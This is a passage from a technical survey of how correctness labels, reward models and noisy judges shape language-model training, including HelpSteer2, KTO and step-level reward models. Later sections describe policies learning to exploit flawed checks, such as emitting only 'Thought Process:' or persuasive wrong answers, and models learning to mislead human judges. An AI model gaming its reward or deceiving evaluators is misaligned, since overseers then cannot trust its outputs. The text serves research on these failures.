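| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |

Human labels produced the best detector of mistakes from the fewest examples, and their advantage was largest on hard problems. Sampling did best on grade-school problems, where the model that writes the continuations rarely fails. The model judge and sampling labeled the same 860,000 examples, while the human labels covered different problems and solutions, so comparing the first two methods is cleaner than comparing either with human labels.

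The last column reverses the order, though the differences are small and none of the three beat a majority vote (66.2%). This test counts only final answers. When Zhang and colleagues checked solutions with right answers by hand, they found many with faulty steps, especially on harder problems. A reward model can score lower on this test for correctly rejecting such solutions. Human step labels may therefore bring no benefit if only the final answer matters. Anyone who needs sound reasoning should use a test that checks the steps.

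The source of the labels also affects how to combine step scores. Under the sampling method, each score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, so multiplying the scores counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. If each of ten steps scored 0.5, the product would be about 0.001. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked better for models trained on sampled labels, while the product or minimum worked better for models trained on human or judge labels.

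They got their best results by keeping only the examples on which sampling and a model judge agreed about where the mistake was. In a trial, this filter removed about 60% of the data, and the resulting reward model found mistakes about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter model used the filter and reached an average F1 of 73.5, compared with 56.5 for a model trained on PRM800K. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, reached 87.9 with only a prompt. The comparison is with a reward model trained on people's labels, not with people themselves, but it explains why developers had little reason to commission another dataset like PRM800K.

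### What people still label

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes using human step labels to test automatic labels and as a starting point for larger datasets. Recent projects use people similarly. For *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026), researchers checked 450 automatic step labels in a code-testing task and corrected 46. Training can tolerate some random errors of this kind, but the number of corrections doesn't show whether the errors were random.

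*PRO-Step* (2026) reports 84% agreement between a research team and a model that labeled the steps of search-based question answering. When a stronger model audited the same labels, kappa was 0.82 for steps that state an answer, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps. The criterion for a reasoning step was whether it added useful new information, which is vaguer than whether an equation is right.

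Other methods use no human step labels. *StepWiser* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to judge steps, with labels that depend on verified final answers. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), some recent step verifiers learn from formal verification tools. The paper also warns that a policy can learn to exploit a trained step judge, a weakness that fixed answer checks were meant to remove.

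### Answer checks for free-form answers

Final-answer checks have replaced human labels most completely in reinforcement learning, but simple rules can check only some answers. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that 60.3% of the mathematics problems in a collection of exam questions had a single numerical answer that rules could verify. The share was 45.4% for questions across many subjects.

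Researchers extended correctness checking to free-form answers with a learned verifier. The verifier takes the question, an expert-written reference answer and the last step of the model's answer, and classifies the two answers as matching or not. The reward is either that verdict or a score based on the verifier's confidence. To build the verifier without human labels on outputs, they collected 160,000 verdicts from a 72-billion-parameter model and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce them.

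The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train another 7-billion-parameter model on 30,000 questions from each collection. The table shows its accuracy when trained with yes-or-no rewards and one of the three algorithms they tried.

| Reward | School mathematics | College subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 43.4% | 15.0% |
| Fixed rule | 58.5% | 26.3% |
| Verdicts of the 72-billion-parameter model | 61.6% | 28.4% |
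| Learned 7-billion-parameter verifier | 63.0% | 28.1% |

With 100,000 questions, the verifier's lead over the fixed rule widened to 65.0% against 51.7% in mathematics and 35.0% against 16.9% in college subjects. But the fixed rule was a weak baseline, since it checked whether the model's answer contained the reference text, and the mathematics references in the test set averaged between 34 and 54 words. The 72-billion-parameter model also graded the final tests, so the scores would not penalize any errors the verifier had copied from it. However, the larger model's verdicts closely matched GPT-4o's, with a kappa above 0.86.

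This approach still needs people, but they write reference answers instead of judging outputs. One expert answer can be used to check every output a model gives to that question, which makes much better use of scarce expertise. However, the verifier does not check the reasoning and cannot work without a reference answer. Su and colleagues note that judging an answer without a reference is as hard as finding its first mistake.

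### Proofs and the limits of lay judges

Informal proofs are the clearest case in mathematics where annotators can't avoid that harder judgment. A proof ends with the statement it set out to prove, so a wrong final answer can never reveal a mistake. The same is true of the grade-school solutions with right answers, on which screened annotators reached a kappa of only 0.34, even though they had reference solutions and the arithmetic was elementary.

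Ordinary crowd workers are therefore unlikely to fill this gap by reading whole proofs, especially now that leading models solve some research-level problems. More than three quarters of the candidates failed a test on grade-school mathematics. Combining their votes would not help much, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. Longer proofs also give readers more chances to object wrongly. A careful reader who wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps would pass a flawless 20-step solution 67% of the time, but a flawless 200-step proof less than 2% of the time.

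Workers could do narrower jobs, such as checking a calculation or confirming that a cited source contains the claim attributed to it. Uesato and colleagues suggest several ways to extend what people can judge, including training, work with experts, and help from AI systems that break a problem down or argue opposite sides. With AI help, workers evaluate mistakes the AI has pointed out instead of finding them themselves, so their verdicts depend partly on the AI, as they do when workers consult a chatbot.

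A program can check the steps of a formal proof, so no human needs to judge them. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement has the same meaning as the original problem, and for a research problem that person must understand the field. Lay judges are more likely to be useful for questions that have no reference answer but don't require specialist knowledge, such as whether a reply did what its reader asked.

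## Correctness scores in the training of general assistants

Most questions that people ask a chat assistant have no answer key, and non-specialists can judge the replies to many of them. A true reply can still be useless if it misses the point, so developers of general assistants tend to collect correctness as one rating among several. The main public example is HelpSteer2, a dataset that NVIDIA released in 2024.

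### Five ratings for every response

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 10,681 prompts with two responses each. More than 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations, and NVIDIA's own models wrote most of the responses. About 1,000 annotators in the United States, hired through Scale AI, rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The annotators had no programming expertise, so NVIDIA filtered out prompts that contained code.

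The correctness scale runs as follows:

- 4: completely correct, with no necessary detail missing
- 3: mostly accurate, with a little missing but nothing misleading
- 2: a mix of correct and incorrect information
- 1: mostly wrong or incomplete
- 0: completely incorrect

This scale measures completeness as well as truth. An answer containing only true statements gets a 3 if it leaves something out. Annotators also ticked boxes for incorrect, irrelevant or missing information, and could mark themselves as unsure when they could not verify a key claim. Their instructions were to rate a refusal due to lack of internet access above a response containing invented facts.

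Annotators rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, because NVIDIA's early analysis suggested that this gave better calibrated scores. The ratings are absolute, but each annotator had a second response for comparison, like the translators who scored several translations on one screen.

At least three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the first ratings differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. Responses had 3.41 annotators on average, so about one in five needed the extra two. NVIDIA kept the three ratings closest to one another, then dropped any prompt for which even these differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. Together with Scale AI's own checks, these steps excluded about half of all annotations from the dataset.

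Agreement on correctness rose from a kappa of 0.47 in the initial collection to 0.72 after improvements to the process and 0.79 after the last filter. Clearer guidelines account for some of the rise, but keeping only the closest ratings also raises agreement, whether or not those ratings are right. For example, the first three annotators might give a response 4, 4 and 0 because only the third noticed that its central claim is false. If two more annotators miss the error and also give it 4, the dataset keeps three 4s and discards the rating from the only annotator who noticed the error.

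### How closely correctness tracked helpfulness

In HelpSteer2, helpfulness has a correlation of 0.943 with correctness, 0.50 with coherence and only 0.06 with verbosity. In NVIDIA's earlier HelpSteer dataset, its correlation with correctness was 0.85. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that newer models nearly always write coherently, so factual accuracy determines how helpful a response is. The correlation may also be high because the correctness scale covers completeness and doing the task the user set, which are a large part of being helpful, and because the same person gave both ratings.

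The correlation of 0.943 between correctness and helpfulness is very high given how much the annotators agreed. The average of three ratings with an agreement of 0.79 has a reliability of about 0.92, by the formula for averaging raters in the section on translation. If two separate panels of three people rated correctness, their averages would therefore correlate at about 0.92, slightly below the correlation between correctness and helpfulness. A reward model can learn little from the correctness ratings that it couldn't learn from the helpfulness ratings.

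NVIDIA trained a reward model to predict all five ratings at once by minimising the squared errors. To train language models, it combined three of the predictions:

reward = 0.65 · helpfulness + 0.8 · correctness + 0.45 · coherence

Correctness has the largest weight. If two responses are equally coherent, one rated 3 for helpfulness and 4 for correctness scores 0.15 higher than one rated 4 for helpfulness and 3 for correctness. NVIDIA chose the weights that best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench, a public test for reward models. When two ratings are nearly identical, such a search can shift weight from one to the other with little effect on the result, so the larger weight on correctness is not a measure of its importance.

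The weight on correctness in the combined reward guarantees little about the trained policies. NVIDIA started from a Llama 3 70B model trained by imitation and tried several methods. One was PPO on the combined reward. Another was direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs in which the response with the higher *helpfulness* rating won.

| Training | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
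| Imitation only (start) | 0.603 | 7.96 |
| DPO on pairs chosen by helpfulness | 0.632 | 8.04 |
| PPO on the combined reward | 0.563 | 8.13 |

MT-Bench is a score from a language model judge, and TruthfulQA measures how much probability a model gives to the true options in multiple-choice questions. The TruthfulQA score fell in the PPO run, which included correctness in its reward, and rose in the DPO run, which used helpfulness alone. Wang, Dong and colleagues credit the DPO gain to the close link between helpfulness and correctness. They suspect that PPO did worse because the training prompts included few multiple-choice questions. If so, the drop may have little to do with truthfulness in ordinary conversation. Because the two runs used different algorithms, comparing them can't isolate the effect of the correctness rating.

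### Ratings and preferences on the same responses

The annotators had also chosen which of the two responses they preferred, and NVIDIA released those choices a few months later. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used them to compare ratings with preferences on the same prompts and responses, which earlier public datasets did not allow.

After rating both responses, annotators said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, but they could say that neither response was valid, an option that ordinary comparisons lack. NVIDIA excluded these "neither" judgments from the data used to train its preference models.

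It again kept the three closest judgments and averaged them. It then dropped the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement and the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero, leaving 7,118 pairs. Kappa was 0.49 for the raw preferences and 0.88 after filtering.

The researchers trained reward models with three main objectives. The first learns from ratings, and the other two learn from preferences:

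regression: (h − r)²

Bradley–Terry: −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

scaled Bradley–Terry: −m · log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here r is the model's score, h is the helpfulness rating, and m is 1, 2 or 3 for slightly better, better or much better. The scaled version makes the model learn more from pairs with a clear winner. The margin method that Meta used for Llama 2 instead subtracts m inside the sigmoid. If annotators call one response much better and the model scores it 1 point higher, the margin loss is 2.13, even though the model has the order right, while the scaled loss is 0.94. If the model scores it 3 points lower, the margin loss is 6.00 and the scaled loss is 9.15.

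The researchers combined the two kinds of label by training a model first on the helpfulness ratings and then on the preferences with the scaled loss. For the final version, they extrapolated by multiplying the change in the parameters between the two stages by 1.52. RewardBench contains 2,985 pairs of responses in which the better one is known, and its reasoning category consists of correct and incorrect answers to mathematics and coding problems.

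| Reward model trained on | RewardBench, overall | RewardBench, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All five ratings | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 | 95.8 |
| Preferences, Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 97.9 |
| Preferences, scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 96.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences (scaled) | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| The same, extrapolated | 94.1 | 98.1 |

The choice between ratings and pairwise preferences made little difference to the reward model, as in the 2018 translation study. The best model trained on ratings and the best one trained on preferences alone were 0.3 points apart. Using both helped slightly, but the order mattered, and training on preferences first and helpfulness ratings second gave only 92.2.

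These gaps are small, and the researchers chose which saved version of each model to report by its RewardBench score, so differences of less than a point are hard to interpret. After publication, they learned that 42 of their prompts partly overlapped with the benchmark's. Retraining the combined model without those prompts lowered its score from 93.7 to 93.3.

Preferences contained information that the ratings lacked. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also converted the ratings into preference pairs and trained a policy on them with DPO. It scored 47.7 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts on which a language model judges the responses, compared with 52.8 for a policy trained on the preferences that annotators gave directly.

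### Whether the correctness rating helped

Neither NVIDIA study isolates the effect of the correctness rating. Dropping correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together raised the RewardBench score from 92.4 to 93.0, but no run added or removed correctness alone. Such a run might not have revealed an effect anyway, because the correctness and helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.943.

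The scores in the reasoning column are a discouraging hint. Those tests measure whether a model prefers the right answer to the wrong one, which is exactly what a correctness rating should teach. The model trained on all five ratings did worst on them, almost 3 points below the plain preference model, possibly because the annotators rated ordinary conversation, which offers little practice in checking equations or code.

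The trained policies can't settle the matter either, because their reward model was trained on helpfulness ratings and preferences, without correctness ratings. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with PPO and also with REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method. For REINFORCE, they sampled four responses to each prompt and used the average reward of the other three as the baseline for each response.

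| Training | Arena Hard | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Coding (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 55.7 | 91.6 | 80.5 |
| PPO | 58.6 | | |
| REINFORCE | 85.0 | 90.9 | 83.5 |

REINFORCE produced a very large gain on Arena Hard, and the trained model's responses to another set of prompts were 27% longer. Accuracy on questions with known answers hardly changed, apart from a 3-point change on coding. The general knowledge score went from 82.2 to 82.4. A policy can thus score far higher with a judge without becoming noticeably more accurate. The judge was a language model, and the researchers warn that it may be too weak to evaluate responses from models of this quality.

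The researchers also ran PPO with an older reward model trained on all five HelpSteer2 ratings. The resulting policy scored 49.3 on Arena Hard, compared with 58.6 for the policy trained with the newer reward model. But the two reward models started from different versions of Llama, and the newer run included a second round of training, so the correctness rating is only one possible cause of the difference.

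Regression gives scores that mean the same thing on any prompt, a practical advantage that benchmark results don't measure. A predicted helpfulness of 4 always means "perfectly helpful", so a developer can discard every response below 3. By contrast, the best combined model, which ended its training on preferences, scored the benchmark's responses between −33.5 and 2.7, and a response scored −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse.

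### Good and bad labels without pairs

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains the policy directly on outputs labelled desirable or undesirable, so a developer who has verdicts on single outputs doesn't need to build pairs from them. Like Span-KTO, the variant that the Qwen Team used on engineers' replies, it makes good outputs more probable and bad ones less probable, relative to how far the whole policy has moved. KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people weigh gains and losses.

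A developer can correct for an imbalance between the two labels by weighting them separately. With 1,000 desirable outputs and 10,000 undesirable ones, a weight ten times as large for the desirable ones gives both groups the same total influence. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that its method matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and still matched DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. Even a simplified PPO with a reward of +1 for every good output and −1 for every bad one did as well as DPO on every model except the largest, Llama-30B.

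This is good evidence that preference training does not need pairs. It is much weaker evidence for correctness labels, because the training labels in the main comparison recorded preference rather than correctness. They came from splitting existing preference pairs and labelling the winner "good" and the loser "bad", so if both answers were false, the better-written one was still labelled "good". The tests of the trained models included tasks with definite answers, such as mathematical reasoning, as well as judgments by people and GPT-4. In the comparison that included the cruder method, the differences between training methods were statistically significant only for models with 13 billion parameters or more.

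Later work has moved closer to rewarding correctness. *MR-Align* (2025) uses KTO's single-output labels to make reasoning models more factual, and notes that KTO works well with unequal numbers of good and bad examples. This matters for correctness labels, which are mostly positive for a strong model and mostly negative for a weak one.

### Slight preferences and ties

Preference labels can also carry more detail without becoming ratings. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, point out that Meta collected four strengths of preference for Llama 3, then merged the top two and discarded the others. They propose keeping all the labels by giving each a number Z between 0 and 1 and minimising

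−Z log sigmoid(r_A − r_B) − (1 − Z) log sigmoid(r_B − r_A)

When Z is 1 or 0, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. A tie has Z = 0.5, which pulls the two scores together. With a label of 0.8 for "slightly better", the loss is lowest when A scores 1.39 higher than B, since sigmoid(1.39) is 0.8, whereas a label of 1 always pushes the scores further apart.

The method assumes that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers response A. To make this more likely, Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response. This asks annotators to predict other people's opinions, so for a question of fact, it would build any popular misconception into the label.

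They tested the idea on two small models, with RewardBench as the test of new material.

| Labels | Accuracy, Llama 1B | Accuracy, Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels (with ties) | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Allowing ties brought most of the improvement. But the researchers drew the graded labels at random from a larger reward model's probabilities instead of collecting them from people, so the labels were guaranteed to meet the method's main assumption. Labels from real annotators may not meet it, because people may use "slightly better" inconsistently.

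A second experiment fixed the number of pairs and varied the share of ties. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, Gemma's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 84.9%, while Llama's stayed at about 77%. When half were ties, both models scored lower than they did without ties. When all were ties, a model could satisfy every label by giving all responses the same score, and accuracy fell below 50%.

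### Testing reward models on preference and on correctness

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a reward model's agreement with people's preferences or its ability to pick correct answers better predicts the quality of the policy trained with it.

The preference test used 16,038 votes from 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models and pick the better reply. These voters are much closer to an open crowd than NVIDIA's annotators are. The correctness test used questions on general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and following instructions whose answers a program could check. Four models wrote 32 responses to each of their questions, and the reward model had to choose between a right response and a wrong one from the same model.

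The researchers then trained nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the highest-scoring response became the preferred one in a DPO pair. The researchers deployed the resulting models on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, where these models and some baselines received a total of 12,190 votes.

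Accuracy on the preference test predicted those votes better than any of the correctness measures. Of the correctness tests, mathematics was the most informative. The researchers report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations overall and the outcome, but with only nine reward models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.95. A reward model's scores in its weakest areas also predicted the votes better than its average score, perhaps because a policy learns during training to exploit whatever its reward model scores inaccurately.

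The outcome in this experiment was a crowd preference, which favours the preference test. Someone who wanted a policy with fewer false answers would need to count false answers after training, and the ranking of the two tests might then reverse. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the votes for style, the preference test became slightly less predictive, but the correctness test did not.

NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter reward model, trained on HelpSteer2, had topped RewardBench in June 2024, but the policy trained with it came last of the nine. That policy had an Arena score of 1172, statistically indistinguishable from the 1178 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before training. The best policy scored 1216, which corresponds to beating the original model in about 55% of votes. Among these strong reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with *worse* policies. RewardBench gaps of a point or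 less between NVIDIA's training objectives are therefore a poor basis for choosing among them.

### Rubrics with correctness as one item

In 2025 and 2026, developers increasingly trained assistants on rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for judging responses, often written for one particular prompt, with a weight for each item. The reward is typically the weighted share of criteria that a response meets:

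reward = Σ w_k · c_k / Σ w_k

where c_k is 1 if the response meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't. The boxes that HelpSteer2's annotators ticked for incorrect or missing information were a simple forerunner, but they were the same for every prompt. A rubric for a question about planting tulip bulbs might give 5 points for naming autumn as the season, 3 for the right depth, and 1 each for plain language and brevity.

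Subject experts write some rubrics and language models draft others, sometimes from a reference answer. Another language model usually grades the responses, because training produces far too many for people to grade. As with the reference answers in the previous section, people contribute by deciding in advance what a good response must contain rather than by judging responses.

Specific criteria also make grading easier for people. A worker who knows nothing about gardening can check whether a response says "autumn", even if they can't judge whether the response is correct. A detailed list of criteria similarly helped the people who judged web pages for the Qwen Team.

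A response can still make up for an incorrect answer by meeting the other criteria. A response that recommends planting tulips in spring but meets every other criterion scores 0.5, the same as one that gets the season right but meets no other criterion. A developer can prevent this by giving no reward unless the response meets the correctness criteria.

Errors that the rubric's writer did not foresee are harder to handle. If the response adds that tulips grow from seed within a month, no rubric item covers the claim, so the error does not lower the score. The writer can add the item "contains no false statements", but the grader then has to check every claim in the response without a list of answers.

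## When the judges are wrong

The damage from wrong verdicts depends less on how many there are than on whether the policy can learn to cause them. A worker who clicks the wrong button one time in ten slows training down, but one who believes anything written in a confident tone rewards the policy for writing that way.

### Errors that have nothing to do with the output

Suppose judges accept wrong outputs at rate a and reject right ones at rate b, whatever the outputs look like. Let r\* be the true reward, 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong output then gets an average label of a, and a right one gets 1 − b. One formula covers both cases:

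average label = a + (1 − a − b) · r\*

Subtracting the baseline removes the constant a, because every output receives it. This leaves the true advantage multiplied by 1 − a − b, which statisticians call Youden's index, or J. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, J is 0.7. For a policy that is right one time in four, the advantage of a correct output then shrinks from 0.75 to 0.525 on average, and that of an incorrect output from −0.25 to −0.175, so training moves in the same direction but in smaller steps.

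The Python programmers who judged assertions had a = 0.51 and b = 0.26, so one programmer's verdict would keep only 23% of the signal.

If a + b = 1, right and wrong outputs get the same average label, so the policy can't learn correctness from the labels. For example, a worker who clicks "correct" 90% of the time without reading accepts 90% of wrong outputs (a = 0.9) and rejects 10% of right ones (b = 0.1). If a + b is greater than 1, wrong outputs get a higher average reward than right ones, and training makes the policy worse.

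GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average gap between right and wrong outputs then becomes J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy labels. Noise changes σ as well as J, so the loss depends on how often the policy is right. For a = 0.2 and b = 0.1:

| Policy is right | Gap with clean labels | Gap with noisy labels | Signal kept |
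|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of the time | 7.1 | 1.7 | 24% |
| 25% | 2.3 | 1.4 | 63% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 70% |
| 90% | 3.3 | 1.9 | 56% |

Label noise does the most harm on hard questions. When labels are clean, a rare correct answer stands out, and dividing by the small standard deviation of the rewards (σ) magnifies its effect. But with noisy labels, most of the answers that receive a reward of 1 on a hard question are wrong.

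Noise also produces updates where correct labels would produce none. Suppose all four answers in a group are wrong and a, the chance that a wrong answer is labeled correct, is 0.2. There is then a 59% chance that the four labels are not all the same, in which case GRPO makes some wrong answer more probable. These updates cancel out in the long run only because they are random.

Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors affect the speed of learning but not its final result, provided that J is above 0. They estimate that halving J roughly doubles the number of training steps. Their conclusion assumes unlimited training and no KL penalty. With a penalty, the exact solution multiplies the odds of a right output by e^(J/β), compared with e^(1/β) for clean labels. In the earlier example with β at 0.5, clean labels took a model from 20% right to 65%. When J is 0.7, the model reaches only 50%,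 however long training lasts. Lowering β to 0.35 would restore the 65%.

A developer who knows both error rates, from gold questions for example, can also correct the labels directly by replacing each one with

(label − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, "correct" becomes 1.14 and "wrong" becomes −0.29. Right outputs then average exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0, but the corrected labels vary more than the original ones. When J is small, dividing by it amplifies the noise as well as the signal.

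### Training on deliberately corrupted rewards

Researchers have tested these predictions by corrupting the results of an automatic check, which lets them control the error rate. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks and found that it improved when J was above 0 and got worse when J was below 0. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), which compares 58 studies of faulty checks, reports that this model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. It also reports that, at J = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones. Of two judges with the same J, the more lenient one therefore seems to do more harm.

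Larger error rates can have surprisingly small effects. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi cover, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, even though the rewards were reversed on 40% of the training questions. With clean rewards it reached 75.9%. At 50%, where J is 0, it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the theory predicts only slower learning. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. They trained for a fixed amount, with a KL penalty and no clipping. In a short test, restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points.

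The pattern of the errors matters too. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Gupta and Joshi randomly flipped unit test results during code training. When they flipped the results for whole groups of programs at once, at rates of up to 15%, the best validation reward stayed within 2 points of the run without flips. Flipping 10% of individual samples lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Individual flips did more damage even at a lower rate, perhaps because they create false differences between equally good programs, while flipping a whole group leaves those programs with equal scores.

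These experiments probably make training look more robust than it is. In one of the studies under review, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so most of the 29.1-point gain must have another cause. Researchers dispute what it is. One possible explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

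A wrong answer key is a different kind of error, because it rewards the same mistake every time. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports training on keys replaced by the model's own wrong answers. With every key replaced, accuracy was 8.6 points lower than with correct keys on MATH-500 and 11.4 points lower on AIME, a harder competition. Even replacing 20% to 30% of the keys measurably lowered accuracy. In another of the paper's experiments, human annotation errors in a dataset of database queries lowered accuracy by 5% to 12%. This is the closest of these experiments to a crowd's errors, although the annotators wrote reference queries and did not judge outputs.

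*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) corrupted answer keys in a similar way, by sampling 96 answers to a question and marking the most common wrong one as correct. Qwen models still improved on new questions when almost all the keys were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new questions, which suggests that they had learned the wrong answers.

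Ordinary lenient checks can be fairly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines programming tests that let some wrong programs through. Gupta and Joshi report that these tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points while accuracy on separate tests barely changed. Close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. But on average such programs did not become more common during training, and the policy learned no general way to make a bad program pass.

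### A persuasive wrong answer

The result changes when acceptance depends on how an output looks. Suppose judges accept 70% of plain right answers, 20% of plain wrong ones and 80% of persuasive wrong ones. At the start, 40% of the policy's answers to a question are plain and right, 50% are plain and wrong, and 10% are persuasive and wrong.

On average, the judges accept 30% of the wrong answers and reject 30% of the right ones, so J is 0.4 and the theory for random errors predicts steady improvement. But the exact solution for penalised training gives a different result as β falls and the penalty weakens.

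| β | Right | Plain wrong | Persuasive wrong | Judges accept | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 50% | 10% | 46% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 26% | 17% | 59% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 66% | 7% | 27% | 69% | 68% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 0.5% | 40% | 74% | 79% |
| 0.05 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 76% | 80% |
| 0.02 | 3% | 0% | 97% | 80% | 80% |

At first the policy mostly gives up plain wrong answers, and accuracy rises. Once those are nearly gone, what remains is right answers and persuasive wrong ones, and the judges slightly prefer the persuasive wrong ones. Accuracy peaks just as J reaches 0 and then collapses, but approval keeps rising, so a developer who watches only the approval rate sees what looks like steady progress.

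In this example, the share of wrong answers the judges accepted rose from 30% to 80% because training changed which wrong answers they saw, even though the judges stayed the same. The judges' error rate before training can therefore poorly predict their error rate afterward.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) demonstrates the effect with arithmetic problems and checks that have known flaws. Gupta and Joshi report that a check that accepted any answer containing the word "python" cut the share of problems solved from 85.6% to 0.6%, while one that accepted answers opening with "Certainly" held it at 64.3%. When the flaw worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. The harm depended on how often the policy already produced the trigger and how well the trigger went together with right answers. A check with a lower average error rate could even do more damage. For example, one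 check accepted numbers close to the true answer, whether above or below it.
Restricting it to only one side lowered the initial error rate but made the trained model worse, probably because the one-sided flaw taught the model to overestimate or underestimate.

Language-model judges have flaws of this kind even when nobody plants them. In one training run that Gupta and Joshi cite, the judge could be fooled by phrases that introduce reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs ended up being just the words "Thought Process:". Human judges would not approve such outputs, but they have other weaknesses.

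### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured one of them in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They asked workers on Prolific, a marketplace for research participants, yes-or-no questions about model outputs, including whether each was factually incorrect, which is a correctness judgment in the strict sense. Other workers rated the overall quality of the same outputs from 1 to 5.

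The researchers varied the tone by giving the models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority. Tone might also change the number of real errors, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The workers missed factual errors that the researchers found, with more missed in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. By the researchers' count, cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones (they tended to be shorter and claim less), but the workers reported more, so a reward based on the workers' judgments would have penalised the more accurate style.

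The comparison depends on labels from researchers who had proposed the hypothesis, and they concede that those labels are not strictly unbiased. A separate check supports the broader point that workers judge correctness partly by general impression. The researchers showed some outputs with a prompt the model had not been answering. Workers marked these outputs down for factual errors too, even though changing the prompt makes an output irrelevant without changing whether its facts are true.

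Overall quality scores were no more reliable. Refusing to answer lowered them most, while factual errors lowered them much less. The scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness, though this may be because good answers sound more assertive. Asking judges specifically about errors gives factuality a separate label, but an answer's tone can still bias that label.

### Judges with three minutes and five thousand tokens

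Hosking and colleagues trained no policy on their labels. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained policies on imperfect rewards and had people judge the outputs before and after. Those people's verdicts served only as the test. The training rewards were:

- for questions about long passages, a reward model fitted to individual human verdicts on answers and supporting arguments, which other people had given in an earlier study without a time limit
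- for the same questions in a separate run, a reward model fitted to preference votes from Chatbot Arena
- for programming problems, 1 if the program passed the two simplest unit tests and 0 otherwise

The unit tests stood in for human verdicts because a pilot study had found that people checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. The unit test results correlated with the judges' verdicts almost as strongly (0.59) as two judges' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

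The policies were 7-billion-parameter models trained with PPO. For the passages, 35 screened Upwork freelancers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, using the model's argument and a passage of about 5,000 tokens. For the programs, 10 students of computing or electronics had ten minutes and could run the code. All the judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which model they were judging.

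| Training reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | All verdicts wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Model of human verdicts | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
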